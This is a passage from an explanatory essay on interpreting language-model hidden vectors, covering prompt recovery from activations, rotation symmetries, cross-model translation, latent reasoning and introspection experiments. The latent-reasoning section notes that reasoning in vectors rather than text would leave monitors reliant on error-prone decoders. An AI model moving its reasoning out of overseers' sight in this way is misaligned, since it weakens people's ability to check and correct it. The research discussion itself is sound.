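The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps of limited size. It also requires a way to distinguish prompts of different lengths, for which the proof sketch uses position embeddings. A rotary model without a BOS token has no such way. It gives "dog" and "dog dog" the same final vector whatever its weights, as the argument about identical tokens showed. The distance between the two vectors is therefore always zero, and the proof doesn't apply to this pair unless the model has a BOS token.

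Computers also don't store exact real numbers, a caveat that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats. A hidden vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 components of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some long prompts must share a vector.

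Such collisions seem to be extremely rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts per model, drawn from 100,000 prompts, and found none. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest vectors were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This gave up to 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

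The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the model's weights and the hidden vectors from one layer at every position, not just the last position. It runs candidates for the first token through the model and keeps the one whose vector matches. With that token fixed, it does the same for the second, and so on. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took more than an hour.

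*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different, less reliable search, which let the candidate vary continuously and chose a real token only at the end. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer search and more candidates in the final check. Most errors involved common function words, while content words were almost always right. Anyone who stores hidden vectors should still treat them as the user's text.

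But recovering the prompt doesn't show what the model concluded from it. If SIPIT succeeds on the question about the animal that spins webs, it returns the question, and finding out whether the model has identified the spider still takes a lens or an intervention. The theorem also holds at random initialisation, when the model hasn't learned anything and has no conclusions to read. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* sketches an extension to the model's output probabilities, but a table of next-token probabilities can identify the prompt without being a record of the model's reasoning.

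Nikolaou and colleagues argue that their result gives probing a sound foundation, because a failed probe can't mean that the information is missing. The same reasoning makes a successful probe weaker evidence of what the model computed. If the vector determines the prompt, a powerful enough probe could compute anything that follows from the text, including things the model never did.

### Changing the coordinates

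Elhage and colleagues argued against treating the components of a hidden vector as an alphabet, each with its own fixed meaning, because the residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's output if the weights are adjusted to match. Their argument ignored normalisation, but *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that it holds exactly for models with RMSNorm.

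RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, apart from a constant factor. A rotation Q doesn't change lengths, so rotating before normalisation gives the same result as rotating after it. The next layer's input matrix W can then undo the rotation:

(WQᵀ) · norm(Qh) = WQᵀQ · norm(h) = W · norm(h)

A hidden vector (3, 4) normalises to (0.6, 0.8), and a later layer that reads it with (1, 0) gets 0.6. If both vectors are rotated by 90 degrees, the hidden vector becomes (−4, 3), which normalises to (−0.8, 0.6), and the reading vector becomes (0, 1), so the layer still gets 0.6. If the embeddings and everything each layer adds are rotated in the same way, the model behaves as before, even though the first component of the hidden vector has changed from 3 to −4.

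RMSNorm's learned scales act on separate components and would break this symmetry, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the next layer's input matrix can absorb them. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, which treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others. Ashkboos and colleagues move that subtraction into the embeddings and the preceding output matrices, which gives an equivalent model that uses RMSNorm. So even though component 138 of GPT-2 varies with token frequency, GPT-2 has an exact equivalent in which that component has no particular meaning.

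The theorem is also useful for shrinking models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the vectors so that the directions with the least variation came last, then deleted those directions. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks.

Rotation preserves dot products and angles, so it doesn't affect cosine similarities between hidden vectors. Without position encoding, multiplying all of a head's queries by any invertible matrix, not just a rotation, and its keys by the inverse of that matrix's transpose leaves every attention score unchanged.

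Rotary encoding removes most of this freedom. The score now contains a rotation R(n − m) between query and key, so a change of coordinates must preserve the score at every distance. Yao and colleagues show that if all the frequencies differ, only changes within each rotated pair remain. The query and key parts can both turn by the same angle, and one can be lengthened by some factor if the other is shortened by the same factor. For a head of size 128, this reduces the adjustable numbers from 16,384 for an arbitrary matrix to 128, an angle and a factor for each of the 64 pairs. *GaugeQuant* (2026) derives the same restriction for pure rotations and notes that the values keep their full freedom. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports a complete description of the changes that leave rotary attention intact, and calls this group substantially smaller than the one without rotary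 encoding.

A fast pair therefore can't trade places with a slow one, so rotary encoding does give queries and keys something like fixed slots. But angles between keys still depend on arbitrary choices. The keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are at right angles. If we double the first pair in every key and halve it in every query, all scores stay the same, but the cosine similarity of these two keys rises from 0 to 0.6. Yao and colleagues criticise KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding similar keys, on these grounds. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute exactly the same function. Barbero and colleagues' measurements in Gemma mostly avoid this problem because they multiply the query length in each pair by the key length, which cancels the scaling factors.

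### Translating between models

Two models can represent the same meanings with different arbitrary coordinates, just as "dog" and "chien" are different arbitrary words for the same animal. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different models converge as the models become more capable, even between image models and text models.

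Their evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. For each captioned picture, they find the pictures that the vision model places closest to it and the captions that the language model places closest to its caption, then count how many match. If the vision model's three nearest neighbours for a dog are a wolf, a fox and a cat, and the language model's are a wolf, a cat and a car, the models share two of three. Larger models tend to share more neighbours.

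Several later papers disagree about how much this proves. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared the scores with those from randomly shuffled pairs. The agreement on neighbours remained after this correction, but measures that compare all distances at once grew much less with model size. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separated relations from exact distances and tested both at local and global scale. Its global test used minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items.

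Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute both results in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Every such tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88% of the links the models shared, so the tree test mostly repeats the neighbour test. They also show that the correction for chance can destroy a trend if researchers first pick the best-matching pair of layers. In one family of models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, but the trend kept its sign at fixed layers with the original preparation of the data. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

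A translation between two models' vectors is good evidence of shared meaning only if it is simple and works on new text. If the vectors have at least as many components as there are items to compare, a linear map can usually match any model's vectors to any other's exactly, as Yao and colleagues point out, so such a match is weak evidence. Translating by prompt recovery, which means recovering the text from one model's vectors and running the other model on it, gives even weaker evidence.

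In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to meeting this standard. They worked with text encoders, which turn a whole passage into one vector. Their translator, vec2vec, learned to convert one encoder's vectors into another's without ever being given both encoders' vectors for the same text. They trained it to make the translated vectors statistically indistinguishable from real ones, to preserve the relations between vectors, and to recover each original vector after translating it there and back.

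They then measured how often the right vector, out of 8,192 candidates, was the closest to the translated one. The table shows three of the 20 translation directions they tested.

| Translation | Text like the training data | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 1% |

Without translation, the vectors for these pairs almost never matched, so the first column is strong evidence of common structure. In six other directions, the untranslated vectors already matched at least 99% of the time, so success there is weak evidence. The second column shows how much of this structure can depend on the subject matter, although even 1% is far above chance. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

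These encoders were trained to place similar texts close together. The hidden vectors in a chatbot also encode positions, line lengths and whatever else is needed to predict the next token, and vec2vec wasn't tested on them. Lee and colleagues' transfer of steering vectors between language models is more relevant to those hidden vectors. Together, the results suggest that models often arrange topics in roughly similar ways but don't share a common code for everything their vectors contain.

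### Neuralese and latent reasoning

The comparison with language is strongest where vectors serve as messages. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied pairs of agents that learned to cooperate in simple games by sending each other vectors. The researchers called this code neuralese and translated it without examples of correct translations. They matched a vector with a human phrase if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the world. For instance, a vector would translate as "red" if it made the listener expect a red object. This code has two users, and a message's effect on the listener determines its meaning, though only within one game.

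A language model that reasons in text also sends messages, but to itself. A later position can attend to earlier hidden vectors, but each layer can use only the output of the layers below it. What the top layers compute can therefore reach the bottom layers only through the next written token. A token from Llama 3.1's vocabulary carries at most 17 bits, while a hidden vector has 65,536.

Latent reasoning removes this bottleneck by feeding the hidden vector itself back into the model. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to take the last layer's vector as input in place of the next token embedding. The model solved 97% of a set of logic puzzles that require searching through alternatives, compared with 77.5% when it wrote out its steps. This may be because a single vector can keep several alternatives open, while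 a written step usually commits to one. On school mathematics, the latent method did worse than written steps, with 34.1% against 42.9%.

Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, with 3.5 billion parameters, that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Both are small research models, and latent reasoning hadn't replaced written reasoning by 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, writes its reasoning as text. Nothing in latent training requires the vectors to correspond to words, so anyone monitoring such a model would depend entirely on lenses and decoders, which are prone to error.

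### Attributing propositions

We may be able to read a system even if its vectors don't form a language, just as a map can show that Paris is north of Lyon without containing that sentence. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes interpreting AI systems through propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. His long-term goal is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of all of a system's relevant attitudes.

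The log has to record how concepts combine into a sentence, such as "the dog bit the man", and whether the system believes that sentence, wants it to be true or is only considering it. A probe that detects the sentence might respond just as strongly when the model is reading a story that it represents as false.

The main objection is that several interpretations may fit equally well. Suppose a system recommends an umbrella whenever the probability of rain times the harm of getting wet exceeds 1. A probability of 0.2 with a harm of 10 and a probability of 0.8 with a harm of 2.5 both give 2, so the recommendation is the same. Inspecting the system's vectors doesn't by itself show which pair it uses, because someone first has to decide which direction stands for probability and which for harm.

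Philosophers such as Davidson and Lewis addressed this problem in humans by adding constraints, for example that most of a person's beliefs should make sense given their evidence. If the forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, the first interpretation is more reasonable. Interventions can add another constraint. Changing the supposed probability should also affect advice about watering the garden, while changing the supposed harm of getting wet shouldn't. Such tests can rule out many interpretations, but more than one may remain.

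### Whether a model can report on its own vectors

If a model could describe its own vectors accurately, people would have less need of a dictionary to interpret them. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) tested a modest version of this ability. The researchers gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added the same vector, four times as long as a typical hidden vector, to the hidden vectors at every token of one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered. On the same trials, they tested whether a linear probe could identify the sentence from the hidden vector at the last token. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

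| Where they added the vector | Training completed | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Layer 0 | Full base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Layer 6 | Full base model | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The probe could extract the information early in training, long before the model could report it, so the model's 89.6% is weaker evidence of introspection than it appears. The probe scored 37.2% even before any training. In a separate experiment with random weights, a stronger injection and no question in the prompt, a probe identified the sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later, compared with about 11% without an injection. The architecture alone carries a trace of the change forward, much as it preserves the identity of the prompt.

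The added vector also didn't have to mean anything for the model to locate it. Half the trials used directions for concepts such as volcanoes or chess, and half used random directions. When the vectors were added at layer 6, the model located 42.8% of the concept vectors and 32.6% of the random ones. The model can detect that something is unusual about a sentence without being able to identify what was added. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Lederman and Mahowald that found this directly. The models in that work detected a disturbance but couldn't reliably identify its content.

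Rubin and colleagues chose the main setting after looking at results for many others. The choice matters a lot, as the difference between layers 0 and 6 shows, so a poor score at one layer doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. The researchers also haven't shown that the model bases its answer on the signal the probe finds. Vectors with large artificial changes are very different from those a model produces in ordinary use, which are the ones people would want it to explain.
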